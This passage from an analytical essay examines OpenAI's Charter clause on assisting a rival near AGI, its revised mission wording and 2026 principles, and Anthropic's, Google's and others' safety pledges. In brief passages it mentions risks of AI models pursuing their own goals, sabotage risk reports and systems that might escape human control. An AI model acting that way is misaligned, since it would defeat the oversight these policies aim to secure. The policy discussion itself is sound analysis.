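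The testimony also gives some idea of how directors might make such a decision. Asked why he opposed the merger, Sutskever said he simply did not want it. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that Toner told the jury the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Directors so poorly informed about their own company could hardly have judged whether a competitor was ahead of it.

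### The argument that OpenAI should already have surrendered

In March 2026, the blog post *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* argued that OpenAI had met its own condition and should stop competing. It pointed out that Altman's forecasts had shortened until they put AGI roughly two years away, and that OpenAI's GPT models were behind Anthropic's and Google's on public leaderboards, which rank models by test scores or users' votes.

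The post's argument is stronger than it may look. If Altman thought that AGI was two years away and that a rival was ahead of OpenAI, he should have thought the rival at least as likely as OpenAI to reach AGI in that time, even though his forecast was not about Anthropic or Google. The post also relies on the beliefs of OpenAI's chief executive, and OpenAI's view is the most likely to matter in practice.

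Its weak point is the leaderboards, which compare released products, usually on short tasks with clear answers, and are weak evidence of how soon anyone will build a system that can do most jobs. The rankings also change quickly. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reported in September that Astra was about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on an index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, though Fable kept the top spot. By late October, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led that index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was second with 55 points. Astra, Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. Under a literal reading of the leaderboard test, OpenAI would have had to help Anthropic or Google in March and might have had to add Moonshot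 in October, but a company can't undo a merger every time a new model comes out.

The way a test is run can also change a score by more than the small gaps being compared. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% on the standard setup, which removes that memory. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said that even the higher score did not prove AGI.

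The other gap in the argument is that a high score does not show that a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, as the Charter also requires, and OpenAI can dispute both. These objections apply less to the post's broader complaint that OpenAI's behaviour does not match its founding principles. The Charter does not commit OpenAI to explaining why it thinks the condition is unmet, so OpenAI can leave such arguments unanswered.

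### Is the trigger met in late 2026?

The forecasts have changed a lot since March. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. For office work, that is a higher bar than the Charter's definition of AGI, though the definition also covers manual jobs.

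The forecast covers less than 14 months, whereas the example in the Charter allows two years. If the chance per month stayed constant, a 35% chance by the end of 2027 would grow to about 53% over two years, and a 65% chance would grow to about 84%. On these figures, somebody will probably build AGI within the Charter's two-year period.

That forecast covers the whole industry, but the clause is about a single project. For one rival to pass 50%, it would need a 60% to 94% chance of being among the successful developers if anyone succeeds. The leading companies are close enough together that 60% is quite plausible for Anthropic. If "success" means being first, even 60% looks high because OpenAI and Google are so close to it.

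Other forecasters are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, so he too expects it within roughly two years. Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than benchmarks and forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. His evidence is better than the forecasts for judging what AI does at those two companies now. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, the rival most likely to trigger the clause, because it has not released figures of the same detail and quality.

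The best evidence about Anthropic comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that it was making progress roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of its own AI models. Lifland and colleagues cite this finding as the biggest reason for their new forecast. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, Mother Jones reports, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material could have helped competitors speed up their own research. OpenAI, one of those competitors, would need this kind of information to judge whether Anthropic was close to AGI, and Anthropic has good commercial reasons to withhold it as long as it doubts that OpenAI would respond by ceasing to compete.

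It's also hard to say whether any rival is ahead. In the October scores, OpenAI is within a few points of its competitors, but those scores exclude the more powerful models that companies keep for internal use. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when those unreleased models are included.

OpenAI could try to settle the question by saying that it has already built AGI, since no rival could then get there first. Brockman came close to saying this in September, but OpenAI has not formally claimed it, and its published results do not establish it under the Charter's definition. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. Tech Trenches adds that OpenAI's launch materials included no score on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks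 in 44 occupations. The claim could also backfire, because if Astra counts as AGI, so presumably does Claude Fable 5.1, which was about as capable and already topped the Artificial Analysis index.

The timing condition is thus arguably met, based on disputed forecasts, but it is much less clear that a particular rival is ahead. The safety requirement may be the hardest to satisfy. Lifland and colleagues write that companies "are not on track to align" a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to ensure it does what its developers intend. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. If they are right, the rival closest to AGI might not be safe enough to deserve OpenAI's help, and the clause would leave OpenAI free to keep racing against it. Lifland and colleagues call instead for an industry-wide pause followed by an international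 agreement.

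## How has OpenAI changed its stated mission and principles?

The stop-and-assist clause stayed on OpenAI's website from 2018 until at least June 2026, while the company revised its other statements of its mission and principles. OpenAI changed the mission statement in its tax filings five times between the 2016 and 2024 returns. In April 2026 Altman published new principles that left the clause out, and by June OpenAI was presenting them as the guide to its work.

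### The mission in the tax filings

Willison extracted the mission statement from each of OpenAI's annual returns for 2016 to 2024 and compared them.

| Tax years | Goal or mission | Wording on safety | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | "Advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, and openly share plans and capabilities | "Help the world build safe AI technology" | Yes |
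| 2018–2019 | The same, without the sentence about sharing | The same | Yes |
| 2020 | The same, with "humanity" instead of "humanity as a whole" | The same | Yes |
| 2021 | "Build general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity | "Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2022–2023 | The same, but the AI now "safely benefits humanity" | The same | Yes |
| 2024 | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None | No |

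OpenAI cut a sentence about building AI as part of a larger community from its 2018 tax return. The cut was consistent with its Charter, published that year, which had already said that OpenAI expected to publish less.

The 2021 change was bigger. OpenAI had described its mission as helping the world build safe AI, and now the mission was to build general-purpose AI itself. For three years, its tax returns stated a mission that a rival's success could not fulfil, even though the Charter on its website counted the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI helped somebody else succeed.

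OpenAI removed that inconsistency in the 2024 return by adopting the Charter's own mission sentence. In doing so it dropped, among other wording, an aim included in every earlier return, to make AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The Charter's phrase "all of humanity" arguably covers "widely", but it doesn't cover "evenly".

OpenAI kept the phrase about financial return in its tax filings for 2019 to 2023, even though it had a for-profit subsidiary with outside investors in those years. Altman signed the 2024 filing on 17 November 2025, three weeks after the restructuring. By then the phrase would have been hard to defend, because the company's directors may weigh shareholders' interests in most of their decisions.

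### Does it matter that OpenAI dropped "safely"?

Press coverage concentrated on the word "safely". It appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, not in every previous filing, as *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported. Gioino is right about the larger point, however, because every return before 2024 referred to "safe" AI in the mission statement. The six in her headline is the number of versions, so there were five changes.

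Ebrahim, the best-known critic of the change, argues in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* that the deletions "explicitly signal" that OpenAI now ranks profits above the safety of its products. He acknowledges that OpenAI still mentions safety when it discusses the mission on its website. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that it rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to "build safe AGI and share the benefits with the world". On this account, OpenAI changed its wording and approach but kept the goal of benefiting humanity.

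The deletion of "safely" is weak evidence that OpenAI changed its view of safety. The word had been in the mission for two years, and the sentence that replaced that wording was seven years old. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 also keeps the old phrase further down, where the company explains that it formed its Safety and Security Committee because it recognised the importance of AI that "safely benefits humanity". Someone trying to remove safety from the document would presumably have removed that phrase too. It seems more likely that OpenAI pasted in its standard mission sentence.

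OpenAI's staffing decisions give critics better evidence. *OpenAI Report Card* links the new wording to the closure of four safety-focused teams over roughly two years, including one called Mission Alignment. A company that closes a team can move its work elsewhere, but the closure at least changes who does that work.

Ebrahim's other argument, which is stronger, is that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it. OpenAI gives both bodies the same short mission, and the company's directors may consider only that mission when they decide safety and security issues. The mission implies some concern for safety, because a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity, but it doesn't specify how much risk to accept. A director could argue that releasing a powerful model now would help more people than a delay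 would protect. That argument would be harder to make if the mission still included "safely".

### The new principles beside the Charter

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which repeats the Charter's mission and lists five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It is about twice as long as the Charter and covers rather different topics.

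| Subject | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Defined, and named 12 times | Not defined, and named twice |
| Concentrated power | OpenAI will avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" | OpenAI will "resist" AI's potential to concentrate power, and wants democratic processes for key decisions |
| Duty to humanity | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | Absent |
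| Conflicts of interest | OpenAI will act to minimise them | Absent |
| Resources | OpenAI expects to need "substantial resources" | OpenAI defends "buying huge amounts of compute" as a route to prosperity for everyone |
| Safety research | OpenAI commits to the research "required to make AGI safe" | OpenAI needs to make safe systems and continue its alignment work |
| Rivals close to AGI | OpenAI will stop competing with a careful one and assist it | OpenAI expects periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" |
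| Technical leadership | OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge" | Absent |
| Publishing research | OpenAI expects to publish less, but to share more on safety | Absent |
| Users | Absent | OpenAI will give them wide latitude, and err towards caution when it is uncertain about harm |
| Changes to the principles | Absent | OpenAI will explain "when, how, and why" they change |

OpenAI's 2018 and 2026 texts respond to different risks. In 2018 OpenAI worried about a race late in AGI development that would leave no time for precautions, so giving way to a careful rival was a sensible response. In 2026 Altman worried mainly that "a small handful of companies" would control superintelligence, and he proposed making general AI available to as many people as possible. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that he had made a similar argument on his blog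 earlier that month, where he compared AGI to Tolkien's ring of power and wanted "no one to have the ring".

Anyone who thinks this way has a reason to dislike the stop-and-assist clause, since OpenAI would in effect be handing power over AGI to a competitor. Altman does not draw that conclusion in the new principles. But his remedy of broad access does little about the danger that worried OpenAI in 2018, because a developer can build a model too quickly and still give millions of people access to it.

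The closest equivalent to the clause is in the section on resilience, where Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is a forecast with no stated trigger, and OpenAI would presumably decide for itself when such a period had begun. It is clearly a weaker promise than "we commit to stop competing".

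Even so, the sentence fills some gaps in the Charter. It could apply when OpenAI is in the lead, where the Charter promises no restraint. It also implies that OpenAI would pause its own work until the problems were solved. Several rivals could take part at once, so nobody would have to choose which one to assist. If OpenAI turned the sentence into a commitment with a trigger, it might do more for safety than the original clause.

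Dropping the duty to humanity probably has little legal effect, because the directors' duties come from other documents. But the duty had some practical value, because an employee who objected to a decision could point to a published sentence that put humanity first. The new principles contain nothing as blunt. They also omit the claim that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge, though Altman's defence of the company's spending on computing power suggests that it still wants to be there.

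Altman also gives AGI a much smaller role. He names it once in the mission and once in the phrase "other AGI efforts". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) concluded that he had toned down the rhetoric about AGI as the "holy grail". The term was also losing its commercial role. Tech Trenches reports that one day after Altman published the principles, OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement so that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments run through 2030 regardless of its technical progress. Previously, the payments would have ended once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. Brockman said in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". The stop-and-assist clause is now one of the few OpenAI obligations that still depend on how close somebody is to AGI.

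### Did OpenAI delete the stop-and-assist clause?

The Charter is a separate page from the new principles. OpenAI still had it online on 24 June 2026, two months after the principles appeared, with the duty to humanity and the clause about stepping aside for a safer project intact. Several writers nevertheless treated the principles as a new edition of the Charter. Desmarais reported that OpenAI "will no longer step aside", and *Their principles*, a newsletter essay by caput, declared the clause "Gone". Altman did leave the clause out of the principles, and a reader could fairly take the omission as a hint about his priorities.

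Less evidence is available for the period after June. In September, Tech Trenches wrote that the Charter still contained its definition of AGI, and Not For Private Gain treated the clause as a current commitment. The page's exact wording in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

It is also unclear how OpenAI thinks the two documents are related. Machine Herald's *OpenAI Replaces Its 2018 Charter Tone With Five Looser Principles* (2026), an article written by an AI model, claims that OpenAI has said the new principles do not replace the Charter. It gives no quotation or source, and no such statement by OpenAI has turned up. Altman does not mention the Charter in the new principles.

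### Which principles guide OpenAI now?

OpenAI introduces the Charter on its website as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". In its public policy agenda, published on 3 June 2026, however, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "five core principles", which are Altman's, guide its work and shape how it builds AI. OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* describes them in almost the same terms. Neither the June agenda nor the company's corporate structure page, as it stood that month, mentioned the Charter.

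Within six weeks, OpenAI had also shortened Altman's principles for the agenda, keeping only the opening sentence of each. This removed the parts that most resembled commitments, including the line about solving safety problems before proceeding further and the promise to explain changes.

In the agenda, cooperation on safety is mostly a job for governments. OpenAI wants Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to evaluate the most capable models and prioritize monitoring progress towards AI that improves itself. It also suggests that policymakers start considering international bodies to coordinate on the risks. In November OpenAI went on to propose limits on AI capability that all the leading developers would share. Rules that bound everyone would do more to slow a race than one company's promise to drop out, but OpenAI can't bring them about alone,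 whereas it could offer to assist a rival at any time.

The most natural reading is that the Charter and the five principles both stand. Publishing general aims does not withdraw an earlier, specific promise, and nothing in the five principles contradicts that promise outright. The 2025 memorandum supports this reading because it treats the Charter as the statement of the company's principles. But the memorandum also gives OpenAI a reason to keep the Charter online whether or not its leaders intend to follow it, so its continued publication is weak evidence of their intentions. OpenAI is also less likely to consider the promise when making decisions now that it no longer repeats it when explaining itself to governments.

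### The case for revising

Altman defends revision by arguing that AI is too unpredictable for anyone to settle the rules in advance. He gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, OpenAI was nervous about releasing because it did not know how they would affect society. He now calls that worry misplaced, but credits it with leading the company to "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems step by step and learning from how people use them. Revisions could also add precautions. Altman can imagine periods when OpenAI has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which presumably means restricting what users can do to protect society.

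This argument is reasonable, and it would be odd for a company to run itself in 2026 on exactly the ideas it had in 2018. Critics suspect the flexibility is convenient for OpenAI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that the adaptability principle explicitly reserves OpenAI's right to change course. heise online suggests that the commitment against concentrated power could be a response to political pressure and the prospect of regulation.

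The GPT-2 example also doesn't apply to the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI came to think its worry about GPT-2 was mistaken after seeing what happened. It has no comparable experience of giving way to a rival, and nothing since 2018 has made a late-stage race look less likely. The Charter called the timeline to AGI uncertain but said the document would guide OpenAI "throughout its development", so OpenAI had already allowed for some surprises when it made the promise. A general right to update also gives rivals less reason to rely on that promise, even if OpenAI never uses it.

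Much therefore depends on Altman's promise to be transparent about changes, and OpenAI has made a poor start. Altman signed and dated the new principles and acknowledged that OpenAI had become "a much larger force in the world", but he did not list which parts of the Charter he had left out, explain why, or say whether the old commitments still applied. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission to confirm that it remains committed to the clause and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out.

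## What have other AI developers promised, and how have they revised it?

OpenAI's most demanding promise, to help a rival, is still online, but its newer principles omit it. In February 2026, Anthropic instead withdrew its best-known promise, to pause development whenever its safety measures fell behind, and published its reasons the same day. Other developers have revised their promises with less explanation, usually making them weaker. None of them appears to have made a promise like OpenAI's.

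### Anthropic's purpose and its trust

Anthropic has no single equivalent of the Charter. Its certificate of incorporation gives it a public benefit purpose, but directors of a public benefit corporation only have to weigh that purpose against profit, so a lot depends on who they are. Anthropic therefore has an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose some of them. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust would at first elect one of the company's five directors, then two, and then a majority of three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. The certificate also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain major board decisions.

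Five voting trustees run the Trust for a stated purpose, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment to the Trust of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice and then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

The Trust's power is hard to judge. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Anthropic's stockholders can apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust. The newsletter ailabwatch later reviewed the company's certificate in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* and found little unusual except the purpose clause and the Trust's special shares. It concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the Trust probably comes from a separate Trust Agreement, which Anthropic has not published.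 OpenAI's Foundation has more power on paper because it appoints every director of the company it controls.

The Trust also cannot veto changes to Anthropic's safety policy. The board must consult it but makes the decision. The board unanimously dropped the pause pledge in February 2026, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of TIME's coverage, so the directors elected by the Trust supported the change too.

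### The Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's promises of restraint are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in September 2023. The nonprofit now called METR had developed the general idea with Paul Christiano. Anthropic (2023) borrowed the policy's structure from the rules for handling dangerous germs. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and listed the precautions each level required. ASL-2 covered the models of the day, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously to a limited degree.

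Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods. It aimed to design the tests to give warning well before a model became dangerous. If a model reached the warning point before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training it. Its central commitment was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

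This first version made very little allowance for competitors. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models did not make it "acceptable" for its own to pose a catastrophic risk. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" its protocols and called the pause perhaps their most notable aspect.

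Anthropic loosened these commitments in later versions of its policy. In October 2024 it extended the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six, after admitting that its latest round had finished three days late. It also widened the exception for competitors. Under a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and lobby the US government for regulation.

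Anthropic dropped another promise in March 2025, having decided that it added "unnecessary complexity". In 2023 it had committed to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below, so the ASL-4 tests were due before it trained an ASL-3 model. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. By then it had described the next capability thresholds but had left most of the matching safeguards for a future update. Anthropic disclosed the change in the policy's changelog, but the summary on its web page of revisions (Anthropic, 2026) describes the updates as minor and mentions only a new commitment to review the thresholds.

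### The February 2026 revision

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The table shows how its main promises changed.

| Subject | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause whenever safety procedures fall behind | No training or release of potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels" | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
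| Careless rivals | No excuse, except in an "extreme emergency" | Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards | Anthropic "cannot commit" to the highest standards alone |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds listed, with most safeguards still to come | A "strong argument" for safety, recommended to the whole industry |
| Notice of changes | Before they are implemented | Before they take effect | On or before the day they take effect |

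Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a "Risk Report" every three to six months and maintain a public list of safety goals, which it says "are not hard commitments". Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a hostile government from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic will "strive to advance" them but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

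An appendix keeps what remains of Anthropic's pause commitment, two promises to delay "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that the risk is contained. This promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If instead Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

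These conditional pauses cover the easier cases. They do not apply in a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation that most worried OpenAI in 2018. The requirement that every competitor be careful is also hard to meet. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four did would be 41%.

Anthropic's promise about a large lead fills a gap in OpenAI's Charter, which sets no requirement for when OpenAI is ahead. It also fits the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows. Anthropic has in effect promised to use its lead for safety, and to stop doing so once the lead is gone.

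### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what the whole industry does. It says that if one developer pauses and the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME, in a remark quoted by Futurism, that Anthropic felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

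Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this argument limited support. In the earlier example, with capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader drops out, the new leader is 0.4 ahead of its nearest competitor and can choose a safety of 0.8, so the chance of disaster falls to 20%. If the third team's capability is 0.7 instead, the chance stays at 80% whether or not the leader drops out. But the model gives every team the same attitude to risk, while Anthropic's argument works only if its rivals are more careless than it is. That may well be true, but every developer would like to believe it is more careful than its rivals.

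Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the thresholds turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved slowly. Some of the precautions needed at higher safety levels might be impossible for one company, and the think tank RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining those levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

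Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was franker in his own post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, so it is unlikely that the main cause was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that month, which Engadget mentioned in its headline, *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure*. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do that while others carried on. He added that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards sooner and to give regulators something to copy.

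He also thought the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger very expensive obligations. A decision earlier that month shows why this was a concern. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to explain in detail how it had controlled the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling out this level of capability was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, and the new policy removed the threshold two weeks after the decision.

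### The objections

Critics mostly accepted that Anthropic would have struggled to keep the promise, but they objected that people had relied on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented there on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". When he asked them about a different promise, that Anthropic would not advance the state of AI capabilities, they pointed to the policy as the commitment he could hold them to. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions based on the policy.

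Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. But he conceded that readers could easily have taken the policy as a commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". He now said he had only meant that the conditions were clear, and that Anthropic had always been free to change them. This is a fair reading of his words, but the sceptic had wanted to know whether Anthropic would actually stop.

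Karnofsky's strongest defence is that Anthropic had "always" warned that it might revise key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. That is true of the versions from 2024 on, but an exaggeration for the 2023 version, where the emergency exception was far narrower and Anthropic rejected rivals' behaviour as an excuse in a footnote. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that even the later exception was premised on another developer crossing the line before Anthropic did, whereas Anthropic can now cross it first.

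Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by the research group GovAI, write that Anthropic used to start with high standards and reserve the right to lower them if its competitors' were weaker. Now it starts with lower standards and will raise them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. They disliked the update at first but warmed to it, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. If it wasn't going to pause, they preferred that it say so openly rather than make a promise and later use the exception to evade it quietly. Mowshowitz agrees that admitting this early was more honest, but thinks Anthropic should still lose some trust.

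They still worry about what replaced the pause. Releasing a model after promising to pause would have caused an obvious scandal, but if a company states in a Risk Report that the danger is high and that it will go ahead anyway, that is much easier to ignore. METR's Chris Painter warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which small rationalisations add up to a large risk. Other developers that copied Anthropic's policy may also weaken theirs. Anthropic still mostly assesses itself, because the policy requires outside reviewers only for highly capable models whose Risk Reports the company has heavily redacted.

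The first evidence on that point is mildly encouraging. Anthropic let METR review part of its February 2026 Risk Report, although the policy did not require it. The company had concluded that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version. METR was therefore free to disagree in public, but it could not require Anthropic to do anything about the model itself.

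Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times since February. In April it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. By July, the policy also stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix did not cover, though it was already free to pause. An update that month guaranteed access to the unredacted reports for at least 200 employees, down from all staff with regular clearance.

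Anthropic also kept adjusting its definition of a highly capable model. In April it clarified that AI would have to double the overall rate of progress, and in July it excluded cases where AI only prevents a slowdown. The definition may soon matter, because METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, which is close to that threshold. Even if a model crossed it, Anthropic would be obliged to delay only if it also had a clear lead or if its competitors were all careful too.

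### Google and DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in January 2014, the founders reportedly got Google to agree to ban military uses of DeepMind's technology and create an ethics board. Google never published the board's membership. The terms were private, so outsiders could not read them or tell whether Google was keeping them. DeepMind later tried and failed to negotiate a more independent legal structure, and in 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI laboratory. In 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter objecting to Google's military contracts.

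Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, two months after OpenAI published the Charter. Thousands of Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. The principles listed seven aims and four kinds of application Google would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and anything that violates widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

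Unlike OpenAI's, these promises had no trigger, so they bound Google from the first day, and an employee could compare a contract with the list. They still left Google plenty of discretion. It said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, and a phrase such as "internationally accepted norms" is open to argument.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of AI uses it would not pursue, which included pledges on weapons and surveillance. Its new principles call for human oversight and due diligence in line with international law and human rights, but do not rule out any particular use. In a blog post explaining the update, Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They did not discuss the removed pledges.

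Google and Anthropic both cited competition when they loosened their promises. The argument is weaker in Google's case, because a developer that pauses may fall behind in AI generally, while one that refuses to make weapons gives up one line of business and can continue its research. Google could reply that democracies need good military AI if their adversaries will have it. That is a serious argument, but Google could have made it just as well in 2018, when it promised not to build weapons.

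### xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Microsoft, Meta and Chinese developers

Elon Musk's company xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation, with a general purpose of having a positive effect on society. By May 2024 it had given up that status, without announcing the change or giving a public reason. The change became widely known only in August 2025, through state records. Musk had meanwhile been suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The practical loss may be small, since public benefit status mainly permits directors to weigh interests besides those of shareholders.

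Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, promised to have "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. The idea was to avoid the commercial pressure of selling a series of weaker models. The founders also planned to increase capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but did not say what they would do if safety fell behind. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said the company might release something earlier, partly because people may need to see powerful AI to take it seriously.

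Microsoft and Meta have published more about their visions of superintelligence than about rules for building it. In November 2025 Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called for a "humanist superintelligence" that stays within limits and serves people. He has also promised that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape human control, but he did not say how the company would recognise that danger.

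Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 for releasing AI models openly. In July 2025 he wrote that he wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence", but that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta made a more concrete promise in its February 2025 safety framework, which said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu, jointly agreed to set thresholds for severe risk. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so each decides how strict its promise is. Even so, Anthropic's statement that it cannot commit to its highest standards on its own is hard to reconcile with this promise.

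The closest Chinese equivalent to a charter is a set of safety commitments that 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed in December 2024 through a national industry alliance. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect data and be more open about risks. These commitments are more like a code of good practice.

### How the promises compare

| Developer and document | Promise to stop | Promise to assist a rival | Who may amend it | Notice of change |
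|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter (2018) | Stop competing with a careful rival close to AGI | Yes | OpenAI, with no set procedure | None promised |
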